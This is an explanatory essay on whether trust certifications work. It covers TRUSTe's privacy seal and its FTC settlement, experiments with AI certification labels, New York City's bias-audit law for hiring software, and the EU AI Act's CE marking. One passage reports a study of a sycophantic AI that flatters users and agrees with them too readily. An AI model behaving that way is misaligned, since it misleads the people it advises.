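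TRUSTe's history fits the slow-learning explanation reasonably well. Using old membership lists from the Internet Archive, Edelman found that none of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy. This share rose to 1.8% in January 2000, 2.6% in January 2002 and 3.4% in January 2006, when there were 1,554 members. But he had to judge the earlier members by their later behavior, and some may have been better or worse at the time. The 2006 figure is also well below the 5.4% in his main comparison, which covered only members on the internet provider's list of popular sites, so TRUSTe's full membership was closer to the average website than that comparison suggests.

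Large companies had another reason to keep the program going. Edelman notes that TRUSTe's early backers preferred private certification to the regulation that the FTC was threatening. A seal could benefit them by satisfying officials, even if it never increased sales. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, modest voluntary programs reduced officials' support for stricter rules, which suggests that this was a realistic hope.

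Search advertising can attract bad sites too. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, found that search engine advertisements tended to lead to less safe sites than the ordinary results for the same search. In the paper's 2006 draft, 5.9% of Google's advertisements led to untrustworthy sites, compared with 3.0% of its ordinary results. Anyone can bid for an advertisement, but a high place in the ordinary results depends partly on links from other websites, which are harder for a bad site to get.

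### The reviews that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe promised to recertify its members every year. The review was supposed to catch changes that would make an old certificate misleading, such as a new owner or a new use of personal data. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, TRUSTe skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also accused it of misrepresenting its own status. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008 but kept recertifying clients whose privacy policies described it as a nonprofit, and some of those policies still did in the fall of 2013.

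TRUSTe agreed to settle in November 2014. FTC chair Edith Ramirez said that "self-regulation plays an important role in helping to protect consumers," but that TRUSTe had fallen short of its pledge to hold companies accountable. Fox Business' *FTC says firm that offered online privacy certificates didn't check compliance* reported that TRUSTe expressed regret for not living up to its own standards. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of March 2015, TRUSTe neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. The Center for Digital Democracy had asked for stronger sanctions on behalf of several consumer and child health groups.

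The FTC accused TRUSTe of misdescribing its own work. The case established that a visitor could click on a seal, reach TRUSTe's website and read about a yearly check that had not always taken place. This continued for about seven years, and nobody outside the company could easily have known. The case does not confirm Edelman's result, because the FTC did not allege that the companies TRUSTe had failed to review were mistreating anyone's data, and nearly all the missed reviews came after Edelman had collected his figures.

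The FTC's order runs until 2035 and forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting how, or how often, it reviews the companies it certifies. TRUSTe also had to report to the FTC under oath, every year for ten years, on how it assessed members of its children's privacy program. The order does not set a minimum standard for TRUSTe's other seals or require annual reviews of the companies that hold them, so TRUSTe could have complied by doing the reviews or by no longer promising them.

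## Experiments with AI certification labels

The evidence on privacy seals was stronger on which websites held them than on how visitors reacted. The evidence on AI labels is mainly about reactions. Psychologists have shown people certificates for AI systems and measured how they responded. Most of the systems were imaginary, so a certificate could change people's trust in them without making them any safer.

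### Asking people about a future law

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organizations, surveyed 3,513 UK residents. Of these, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the survey published in 2023 (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025). Fewer (65%) said the same of procedures for appealing against an AI's decision. Most respondents (88%) thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of a product that poses a risk of serious harm.

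These answers are predictions about a law that did not exist. The 72% figure refers to laws and regulation in general, so each respondent could imagine a law that worked. A real law comes with exemptions, delays, and news stories about companies that broke it. Some people may also have said yes because they wanted a law, whether or not it would make them calmer.

The ten-point rise may reflect greater worry about AI rather than more reassuring regulation. Over the same period, concern increased about all six uses of AI that both surveys covered, and people who are more worried have more to be reassured about. Researchers in Germany found no sign that telling people about an actual law, the GDPR, raised their trust in the companies that collect data.

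A survey taken after a law has passed would be hard to interpret. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a nationally representative US survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to favor AI regulation, including slowing development or banning some systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to favor it. If a later survey found that Americans who think AI is well regulated also trust AI more, they might trust AI because of the regulation, or a general trust in institutions might explain both views.

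The link with trust in government also suggests that a law would reassure some people more than others. The people who most want a law tend to trust the government that would write it. Those who distrust both the government and the AI companies are probably the hardest to reassure.

### Labels on imaginary systems

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by comparing reactions to the same system with and without a certificate. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) used a real certificate, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a nonprofit foundation. To earn it, a company must satisfy outside auditors on 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and the fair treatment of users.

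The researchers surveyed 302 Swiss adults who matched the census for age and gender. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated both from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated both again, assuming the AI had earned it.

| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Before label | With label | Change |
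|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.6 |

The increases were small to medium relative to the spread of the ratings. People still trusted a certified AI in a high-stakes role less than an uncertified one in a low-stakes role, so the AI's role affected trust more than the label did.

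The study had no comparison group. The same people gave both ratings within a 15-minute survey, and many could presumably guess what the researchers hoped to find. Some ratings might have changed when people were asked again, even without a label.

The researchers also interviewed 12 people, some of whom worried that the label might encourage "blind trust" because it gave no figures for an AI's accuracy. Only two of the 12 felt that the "fair user interaction" criterion covered what they had expected from its name. Average trust still rose in the larger survey, where 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns.

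Later experiments did have comparison groups. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, in which some participants saw a label for "trustworthy AI" and everyone was asked how much they trusted the system and whether they would use it. The first two experiments involved MyJob, a fictional program that decides which job applicants get an interview. They had 128 and 232 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages, most of whom lived in Germany.

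A simple label raised people's rating of MyJob's competence, on a scale from 1 to 7, by 0.95 points in the first experiment and 2.06 points in the second. The label, the program and the questions were the same both times, so the reason for the difference is unclear, and neither figure is a good guide to the effect's true size. A more detailed label, which listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, raised the rating by 2.63 points.

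The third experiment is the most informative. Its 846 participants roughly matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and each rated two systems. One group saw the detailed label on only one of the systems, while the comparison group saw no labels.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Group that saw a label | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| **System labeled for the first group only** | | |
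| Competence | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| Intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| **System labeled for neither group** | | |
| Competence | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Intention to use | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The label raised the competence rating by 0.79 points, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Unlike Scharowski and colleagues, de Almeida and colleagues found no significant difference in the label's effect between low and high stakes. The effect was about the same for a music recommender as for a program that screens job applicants.

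The lower half of the table shows that, as a side effect, people who had seen a label on one system thought less of the system without one. De Almeida and colleagues note that this could give certified companies a competitive advantage, which would be a problem if certifiers were slow or biased. A small developer with a safe product might lose customers because it could not afford the audit. If a lax certifier attracted worse companies than average, as TRUSTe apparently did, its label would shift trust from better systems to worse ones.

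The experiment probably exaggerates both effects. The researchers told all participants that certificates for trustworthy AI exist, and they described each unlabeled system as one that "has not received a certification label", which hardly any real product announces. They also explained that a panel of experts had checked the certified systems against criteria from an advisory group to the European Commission. If that is true, it is reasonable to think better of a certified system.

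The label also increased agreement with statements about the system's goodwill and integrity, such as "MyJob cares about my well-being", by 0.94 points on average. This increase is harder to justify, because an audit might show that a hiring program is secure and treats applicants equally, but not that it cares about them. People seem to have read the label as a general endorsement, which is how Benjamin Edelman thought visitors read privacy seals.

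### Certificates that made little difference

Other experiments have found much smaller effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reported a preregistered online study in which seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, though they did raise it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This makes sense because a seal only conveys the issuer's judgment. A government that wanted to reassure people who distrust it would therefore gain little by putting its own name on the certificate.

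People also seem to give little weight to companies' assurances about themselves. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) found that codes of conduct and self-certification had a negligible effect on how trustworthy people thought an AI was. The criteria for a certificate, and how often the certifier checked them, had a moderate effect. For high-risk uses, people trusted a certificate for the AI application more than one for the company's development process or management. People were more discerning about these labels than Americans are about the term "privacy policy", perhaps because that term does not show that the company wrote its own rules.

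Even very strong evidence of quality does not always impress people. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 520 people imagined investing an inheritance through an online bank. One group had a human adviser with a certificate. The other three had a robo-advisor, a program that invests on a customer's behalf. The researchers gave one of these three groups no further information, told another that a reliable agency had certified the program, and told the last that a mathematical proof showed the program would take their preferences into account.

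Such a proof is called formal verification. It covers every possible customer, whereas testing a program on a thousand imaginary customers can still miss one it would treat badly. A proof could establish, for instance, that anyone who asks to avoid risk will always get a low-risk portfolio.

The certificate and the proof had little effect on trust, though they did affect how well people felt they understood the adviser. The median investment was higher with the verified program, but the difference may have been due to chance. After participants were told that their investment had succeeded or failed, their ratings of trust and dependability changed substantially.

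The participants therefore gave more weight to weak evidence than to strong evidence. One result reveals little about an adviser, because good advice can lose money when markets fall and bad advice can make money when they rise. The proof also did not concern profits. Participants may have misjudged the evidence partly because few people know what formal verification is. In the 2024 study by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants understood verification seals less than any other seals, yet wanted verification the most.

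A "trust tipping point", an idea cited by Tausch and colleagues, may explain why some labels worked and others did not. Beyond this point, a system already seems trustworthy enough that a label adds nothing. The Swiss survey fits this idea because the label helped more where trust was initially lower, but the British experiment does not, because the label helped equally at both levels of risk.

Labels may also matter more when a study draws attention to them. The Swiss participants rated the same AI twice, with the label as the only new information the second time, and the British participants read that some systems had a label and others did not. In the investor study, however, the group without a certificate was not told that it lacked one. Attention can't fully explain the different results either, since the first two MyJob experiments found large effects without mentioning certificates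 to the comparison group. In everyday use, a small logo is one of many things on the screen, so its effect could well be closer to zero than to the British result.

### Before and after using the AI

In most of these studies, people judged an AI they had never used. In an experiment by Magdalena Wischnewski and three colleagues, 644 participants used an AI that identifies bacterial infestations. For some participants the AI had a certificate, and it could be reliable or unreliable with or without one. RC Trust's *Portrait of Magdalena Wischnewski* lists the paper, which was presented at a conference on human-computer interaction in April 2026. The results below come from *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the paper by the consulting company OwnYourAI.

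Before anyone had used the AI, the average trust rating was 3.53 with the certificate and 3.19 without it. Vigilance, or readiness to watch for mistakes, was 3.67 with the certificate and 3.87 without it. OwnYourAI reports these differences as an 11% rise in trust and a 5% fall in vigilance, but the differences of 0.34 and 0.20 points are more meaningful, as with the opposition scores in Vermont.

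The drop in vigilance is a small version of the lulling effect that Viscusi described for medicine bottles. The certificate appeared on both reliable and unreliable systems, so it gave no information about how well the AI would perform. Like TRUSTe's seal, it failed the Bayesian test and should not have raised anyone's confidence, although the participants could not have known it was uninformative. Participants with an unreliable AI initially trusted it more and planned to check it less when it carried the certificate.

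Once participants had used the AI, however, the certificate had no direct effect on their trust or vigilance. How reliable the AI had been was the strongest predictor of both.

The certificate still affected trust indirectly. People expected more of a certified AI, so an unreliable one disappointed them more, and this lowered their trust. For example, someone who expects 95 correct answers out of 100 and gets 70 feels more let down than someone who expected 80.

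This kind of disappointment might also discourage companies with poor products from applying for certificates, if customers are harsher on a certified product that fails than on an uncertified one. That would work against the adverse selection that Edelman found at TRUSTe, but only for products whose failures customers notice.

The certificate also had one clear benefit. Among people with an unreliable AI, those who had seen a certificate were more likely to follow the AI's correct advice. This is probably because people who notice an uncertified AI making mistakes start to ignore all its advice, while those who have seen a certificate keep considering it.

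Using an unreliable AI well requires both following its correct advice and rejecting its wrong advice. Someone who accepted all of its advice would follow every correct answer, but also every wrong one. Suppose an AI is right about 60 of 100 samples, and each sample is either infested or clean, so anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. The table shows two ways a certificate could lead users to follow ten more pieces of correct advice.

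| | No certificate | Certificate makes users more selective | Certificate makes users less critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 40 of 60 | 50 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Wrong advice followed | 10 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| Users' final answers that are right | 70 | 80 | 65 |

More selective users do better with a certificate than without one, and less critical users do worse. Harm to less critical users is a real possibility because vigilance was lower before people used the AI, although it no longer differed once they had used it.

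Warning labels can also change what people say about an AI without much changing how they respond to it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic AI, one that flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Some saw a warning about the sycophancy or its effects. The warnings lowered trust ratings slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and had limited effect on how far the AI's advice swayed people. Participants who saw a warning felt just as understood by the AI as those who did not. A basic notice that the system was an AI did not detectably change any of these perceptions.

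A warning is the opposite of a certificate, and people may respond to the two differently. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the experiments with imaginary systems, which measured only ratings and stated intentions. A label that raises people's stated intention to use an imaginary system may not lead many of them to use a real one.

### Errors that users cannot see

The bacteria experiment is fairly encouraging. A certificate gave people too much confidence in a poor system, but they lost that confidence after using the system. However, people can learn from an AI's mistakes only if they find out about them. A lab worker may discover that a sample was infected after all, whereas an applicant whom MyJob turns down has no way to tell whether the rejection was fair.

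Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five, but its users recognize only one in 20 of its mistakes. They will think it is wrong one time in 100. They will come to trust it as much as they should trust a much better system, and using it for longer will not correct this.

People can misjudge an AI even when they see its advice case by case. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants classified images with simulated AI advice, which got worse for part of the experiment. They reported more trust and less distrust after the quality dropped. Participants who were told to stay skeptical and review every piece of advice performed worse than those who received neutral instructions, so telling users to be careful may not make up for a misleading certificate.

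Rare failures are a separate problem, because most users never meet one. If an AI fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and the failures are independent of one another, then:

chance of seeing no failure in *n* uses = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An AI that fails one time in five has only about a 1% chance of getting through 20 uses without a failure, so its users soon learn that it is unreliable. An AI that fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a dangerous failure, and one that is ten times safer has a 99% chance. Most people would see no dangerous failures from either of these two systems, so they could not tell which was safer. Yet if a million people each used both systems 1,000 times a year, the less safe one would cause about 100,000 dangerous failures and the safer one about 10,000.

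Users can learn from experience that an AI system is unsafe, but with the most serious harms they learn too late, such as after a medical AI has recommended a fatal dose. Other people can learn from the case only if somebody identifies the cause and publishes it.

Economists call a quality a credence quality if buyers have to take it on trust because they can't check it even by using the product. A customer can get some idea of a service's reliability by using it, but will not notice that the company failed to encrypt a file or passed it on to somebody else. The Swiss participants gave the highest importance ratings to the parts of the Digital Trust Label they were least able to check, security and data protection, which averaged 88 and 85 out of 100. They rated reliability lowest, at 77.

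Good performance on visible tasks could even strengthen a mistaken belief about hidden ones. After an AI correctly identifies 500 samples, a satisfied user may assume that the patients' records are safe too, though the results are evidence only of its skill at identifying samples. Similarly, people who saw a label on MyJob became more inclined to agree that it cared about them.

If users can't check these qualities, the certifier has to check them, and recheck them as the system changes. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarizes another 2026 study, based on interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 ordinary users. Both groups wanted independent certifiers, but the ordinary users viewed certification more favorably and preferred annual checks, while the experts preferred checks linked to updates. The experts have the better argument, because a company may update an AI many times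 in a year, and by June a certificate awarded in January could describe a system that no longer exists. Even annual checks are useful only if the certifier carries them out, and TRUSTe failed to carry out many of its own.

Some harms can be detected only by looking at many cases together. If a hiring program invites 30% of men to interview but only 20% of equally qualified women, a rejected woman cannot tell from her own result that anything is wrong. Someone with the records of several thousand applicants could find the difference in an afternoon.

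## New York City's audit law for hiring software

In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which requires employers to check hiring software for bias that a rejected applicant cannot see. The law covers "automated employment decision tools" (AEDTs), programs that score, rank or classify applicants for jobs or promotions. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) held two rounds of public comment before finalizing the detailed rules. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to DCWP's *AEDT FAQ*.

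An employer that uses hiring software covered by the law must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer has to offer one only if another law requires it, for instance because the applicant has a disability. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

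The law relies on disclosure and does not ban biased tools. According to Wright and colleagues, the idea is that job seekers who can see the audit results will avoid employers with unfair tools, which gives employers a reason to choose fairer ones. Vermont's food label also relied on disclosure without changing the food, but New York's law at least requires someone to test the software.

### The impact ratio

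The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often different groups succeed:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most successful group

The hiring program described earlier invites 30% of men to interview but only 20% of equally qualified women. The men's ratio is 30 ÷ 30, or 1, and the women's is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a practice may be discriminatory. To meet the rule, the program would have to invite at least 24% of the women. The rule is a rough guide, not the legal test for discrimination.

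Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the 0.67 but sets no minimum. An employer can post that figure, notify its applicants and keep using the program without breaking the audit law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), not DCWP, enforces the main federal ones.

The auditor calculates a ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Black women. Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, which may be a poor guide to who gets an interview. In this example, a program scores 100 men and 100 women, and the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers.

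| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Got an interview | 15 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.33 |

The published audit would report the 1.00. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues criticize the audits for relying on measures that do not reflect how employers use the tools. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports.

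They also found that many applicants' race or sex was missing from the data, and that tools that appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule could often be violating it once the missing people are counted. Suppose a program advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and 10 of them advanced. If all 50 were women, the women's rate would be 55 of 150, or 37%, and the ratio would fall to 0.73, below four-fifths. A reader of the audit cannot rule this out.

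Auditors may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. DCWP allowed this because ratios based on only a few people are unreliable. But in the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, this exclusion removed 20% of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups.

### Searching as an applicant would

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University checked whether 391 employers had posted audit reports and notices. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, looking through its website and its pages on the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed. Wright and colleagues, who organized the search, then reviewed the students' findings and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed anything. They found 18 employers that had posted audit reports and 13 that had posted notices.

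Of the 391 employers, 267 had openings in New York City at the time. Of those, 14 had posted reports and 12 had posted notices. Most companies in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so the figures may not apply to warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, to avoid harming their own prospects, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Even when the notices and audit reports existed, they were hard to find. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 for a report. Some employers put the information in a website's footer and others in a list of frequently asked questions or among unrelated legal statements. Fewer than a third of the documents that students thought might be audit reports actually were. One employer posted an audit behind a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its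 tool. None of the reports explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

Professionals had just as much trouble finding the reports. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching, partly because the city keeps no public collection of audits. They also noticed employers and auditors replacing the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Anyone who wanted to check whether a tool had become fairer would have needed to save the old audit before it was replaced.

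### Null compliance

The figures do not show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. An employer whose website shows no report may not use a hiring tool, or may use one that the law does not cover. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it, or published it where nobody could find it. It may have sent its notices by email or post, which the law allows. Only some of these cases are violations, and a visitor to the website cannot tell which.

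Wright and colleagues use the term null compliance when outsiders cannot tell whether a missing disclosure breaks the law or the law does not apply. The term describes what the public knows, and each employer is still either complying or not. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers. If only the 14 employers with reports used covered tools, the compliance rate among those hiring in the city was 100%. If 140 did, it was 10%, and if all 267 did, it was 5%.

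Outsiders cannot know how many employers the law covers because coverage depends on how much each employer relies on the tool. Under the rules of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the law applies if the employer uses the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as by a person. Suppose two companies buy the same program. The first gives the program's score 40% of the weight in each decision and the résumé and interview 30% each, so the law applies. The second gives the score 30% and the résumé and interview 35% each. If it doesn't use the score to overrule other conclusions, the law does not apply, even though the program could be equally biased at both companies.

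Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and the law provides no formal way to challenge their decision. Wright and colleagues followed up with the employers by email, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but an employer that would rather not publish an audit can also avoid being covered by changing how much weight it gives the software's output, or by describing its decisions differently.

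Later evidence is also inconclusive. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Such software often includes automated screening, so many tools covered by the law are probably missing from the audits. This isn't certain, because some companies may use the software only to organize applications, and others may not hire in New York.

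### Which audits get published

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that in their experience many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate this rule. Several said that clients with tools covered by the law had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

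One employer had posted a report and taken it down before the students began their search. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer did not respond to questions, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

An employer with a poor audit result has good reason to keep it private. A single continuing violation of the audit law costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, though it is unclear whether each tool, job posting or applicant counts as a separate violation. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.67 would be useful evidence against the employer. No federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish audits under a local law. A lawyer might therefore advise an employer with a poor result that withholding the audit, though illegal, is less risky than publishing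 it.

Selective publication could make hiring software look much fairer than it is. Suppose 100 employers have audited their tools, and half the tools meet the four-fifths rule. If 18 employers whose tools meet the rule and two whose tools fail it publish their audits, 90% of the published audits will show a tool that meets the rule.

A good impact ratio, if the auditor calculated it properly, is a favorable sign about the audited tool, unlike TRUSTe's privacy seal. But people would be wrong to assume that other employers' tools are just as good.

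If the public knew which employers the law covered, a missing report would be a warning sign, because an employer with good results would have little reason to hide them. Under null compliance, the public can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. An employer that uses a biased tool and posts no report therefore looks the same as one that reads every application by hand.

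### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that judged DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17.

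None of these 17 potential violations has been proved in court, and one company may account for several of them. They concerned the quality and data of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors and the way companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP had taken the 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had made some attempt to comply. The review could not measure how many other employers should have published an audit but had not.

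DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received only two about hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The state's auditors tested the system by calling 311, the city's complaint and information line. Three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

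Misrouting probably does not explain why there were so few complaints. If the city lost three out of every four complaints, the two it received would imply about eight in total, in a city with millions of workers. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a missing audit unless they know that the employer uses a tool, that the law covers it and that a report should be on the website. Even the students, who were looking for these documents, mostly could not find them.

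Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that DCWP was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". The council passed the law in the last month of Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration, which gave the department no new resources. The city's technology office advised on the rules, but state auditors found that DCWP seldom consulted it when enforcing them.

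New York City's audit law resembles the pollution laws Murray Edelman described, which brought a sense of victory without the money to enforce them. That doesn't show that the council wanted a law that would do little, since an agency can also fail because its task is unfamiliar.

### The city's response

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That was a weak defense, because a department that waits for complaints will find few violations that applicants cannot see. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. Timko and Schmidt report that it promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and training, and more help from the technology office. It also agreed to check whether companies renew their bias audits each year, and to use interviews, demonstrations of tools and technical documents in its investigations.

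Those methods could reduce null compliance, since an investigator who sees how an employer makes decisions can judge whether the law applies. But DCWP declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It also declined to study why complaints were so rare or to fully investigate all the potential violations the state had identified. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to start investigations itself, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

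Sam Levine, formerly of the FTC, became the department's commissioner around the start of 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that his AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the department will become more aggressive in its work generally, with more money and staff. Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a law firm's June guide, warns employers that compliance could tighten quickly if the department follows the Comptroller's advice. The guide mentions no new fines or rule changes.

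A May 2026 bill, *NYC Council Introduction 919* (intro.nyc, 2026), would create an office of AI oversight inside DCWP, with an online complaint portal and a director who would recommend enforcement. The portal would stop complaints from getting lost, but it would not help applicants discover that they have grounds to complain.

Illinois and Connecticut have chosen different designs. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but not audits. It lets courts consider an employer's bias testing when they hear discrimination claims, which gives employers some reason to test their tools. Employers in New York City may instead fear that a published test will only be used against them.

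### Fairness and applicants' trust

Nobody can tell from the published audits whether hiring in New York became fairer. Wright and colleagues conclude that discrimination could have fallen, risen, or become harder to monitor. The law did change some behavior. It created business for auditors and made some otherwise private information public. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using hiring tools for jobs in New York City but still uses them elsewhere.

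Even that change is hard to evaluate. Applicants gained if the company replaced a biased program with fair-minded recruiters, but if its recruiters are more biased than the program was, applicants lost and will not find out, because no law requires an employer to publish impact ratios for human reviewers.

None of these studies or reviews measured applicants' trust. Few applicants are likely to have seen a notice, and fewer still an audit report, so these documents probably had little effect on what most people believed. News about the law reached more people. Gerchick and colleagues report that when enforcement began, one news outlet wrote that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". They also report that employers and vendors made the audits sound more complete than they were. Readers who believed these claims would have expected much more protection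 than the law provides, since it sets no minimum ratio. Later headlines that the law had "largely failed" may have lowered those expectations.

Research on other employer statements suggests that a notice could either worry applicants or reassure them too much. Wright and colleagues cite a study by Andreas Leibbrandt and John List in which equal-opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers, whom the statements are meant to encourage. They also cite work by Sonia Kang and colleagues in which some minority applicants took employers' diversity statements as a sign that they could safely reveal more about themselves. Employers then used that information to discriminate against them. An applicant who reads a posted bias audit as proof that a company hires fairly could make the same mistake.

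## The EU AI Act and the CE mark

The European Union's AI Act is stricter than New York City's rules, which let an employer keep using a hiring program however badly it scores in its bias audit. From December 2027, companies will have to meet requirements on risk, data and human oversight before they can sell a new hiring program in the EU. They will also have to give the program a CE mark, the two letters that already appear on toys, lifts and medical devices.

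### Trust as a purpose of the law

The preamble to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives "the need to build trust" as a reason why AI and its rules should respect the EU's values. Article 1 lists promoting the "uptake" of trustworthy AI among the Act's purposes, alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes a stronger claim on its website, that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer".

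According to the preamble, AI is supposed to become worthy of that trust through conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Systems that could do serious harm must pass one to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". People are then expected to use AI more because it is safer.

*Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets out in detail what makers must do but sets no goal for what the public should believe. Officials therefore have no target for checking whether trust has risen, or risen too far.

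### A recruitment tool's route to market

The Commission lists software that sorts résumés and ranks job applicants among the "high-risk" uses of AI, along with exam scoring and credit checks. The category depends mainly on a program's purpose, so an employer cannot avoid the Act by giving the program's score less weight, as it can under New York's law.

The maker, which the Act calls the provider, decides whether its own program is high-risk. It can claim an exemption if the program does not pose a significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow task. A program that builds profiles of people cannot qualify, which should rule out most tools that rank applicants. A maker that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the program in an EU database. A 2026 amendment reduced the information it must register, but authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

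The maker of a high-risk program must identify its risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose tests show that the program recommends 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women, an impact ratio of 0.8. One maker might retrain the program until the ratio reaches 0.9, while another might decide that 0.8 is acceptable. The Act sets no minimum ratio, though laws against discrimination still apply. The maker must also use suitable data, keep logs, write technical documentation, give employers clear instructions and make human oversight possible.

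Many of these requirements are general, so the Act relies on harmonised standards to fill in the detail. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request. Makers do not have to follow the standards, but if they do, authorities presume they have met the requirements the standards cover. If no suitable standard is available, the Commission can issue its own "common specifications".

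The maker then carries out the conformity assessment itself. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out three checks. The maker verifies that its quality management system (its internal procedures for designing and testing products) meets the Act's rules. It examines its technical documentation to see whether the program meets the requirements. It also confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the program after sale match the documentation.

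After that, the maker signs a declaration of conformity, registers the program in the public part of the EU database and attaches the CE mark.

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the tool is high-risk | Maker |
| Find and reduce risks, and judge what remains | Maker |
| Write the harmonised standards | European standards bodies |
| Assess whether the tool conforms | Maker |
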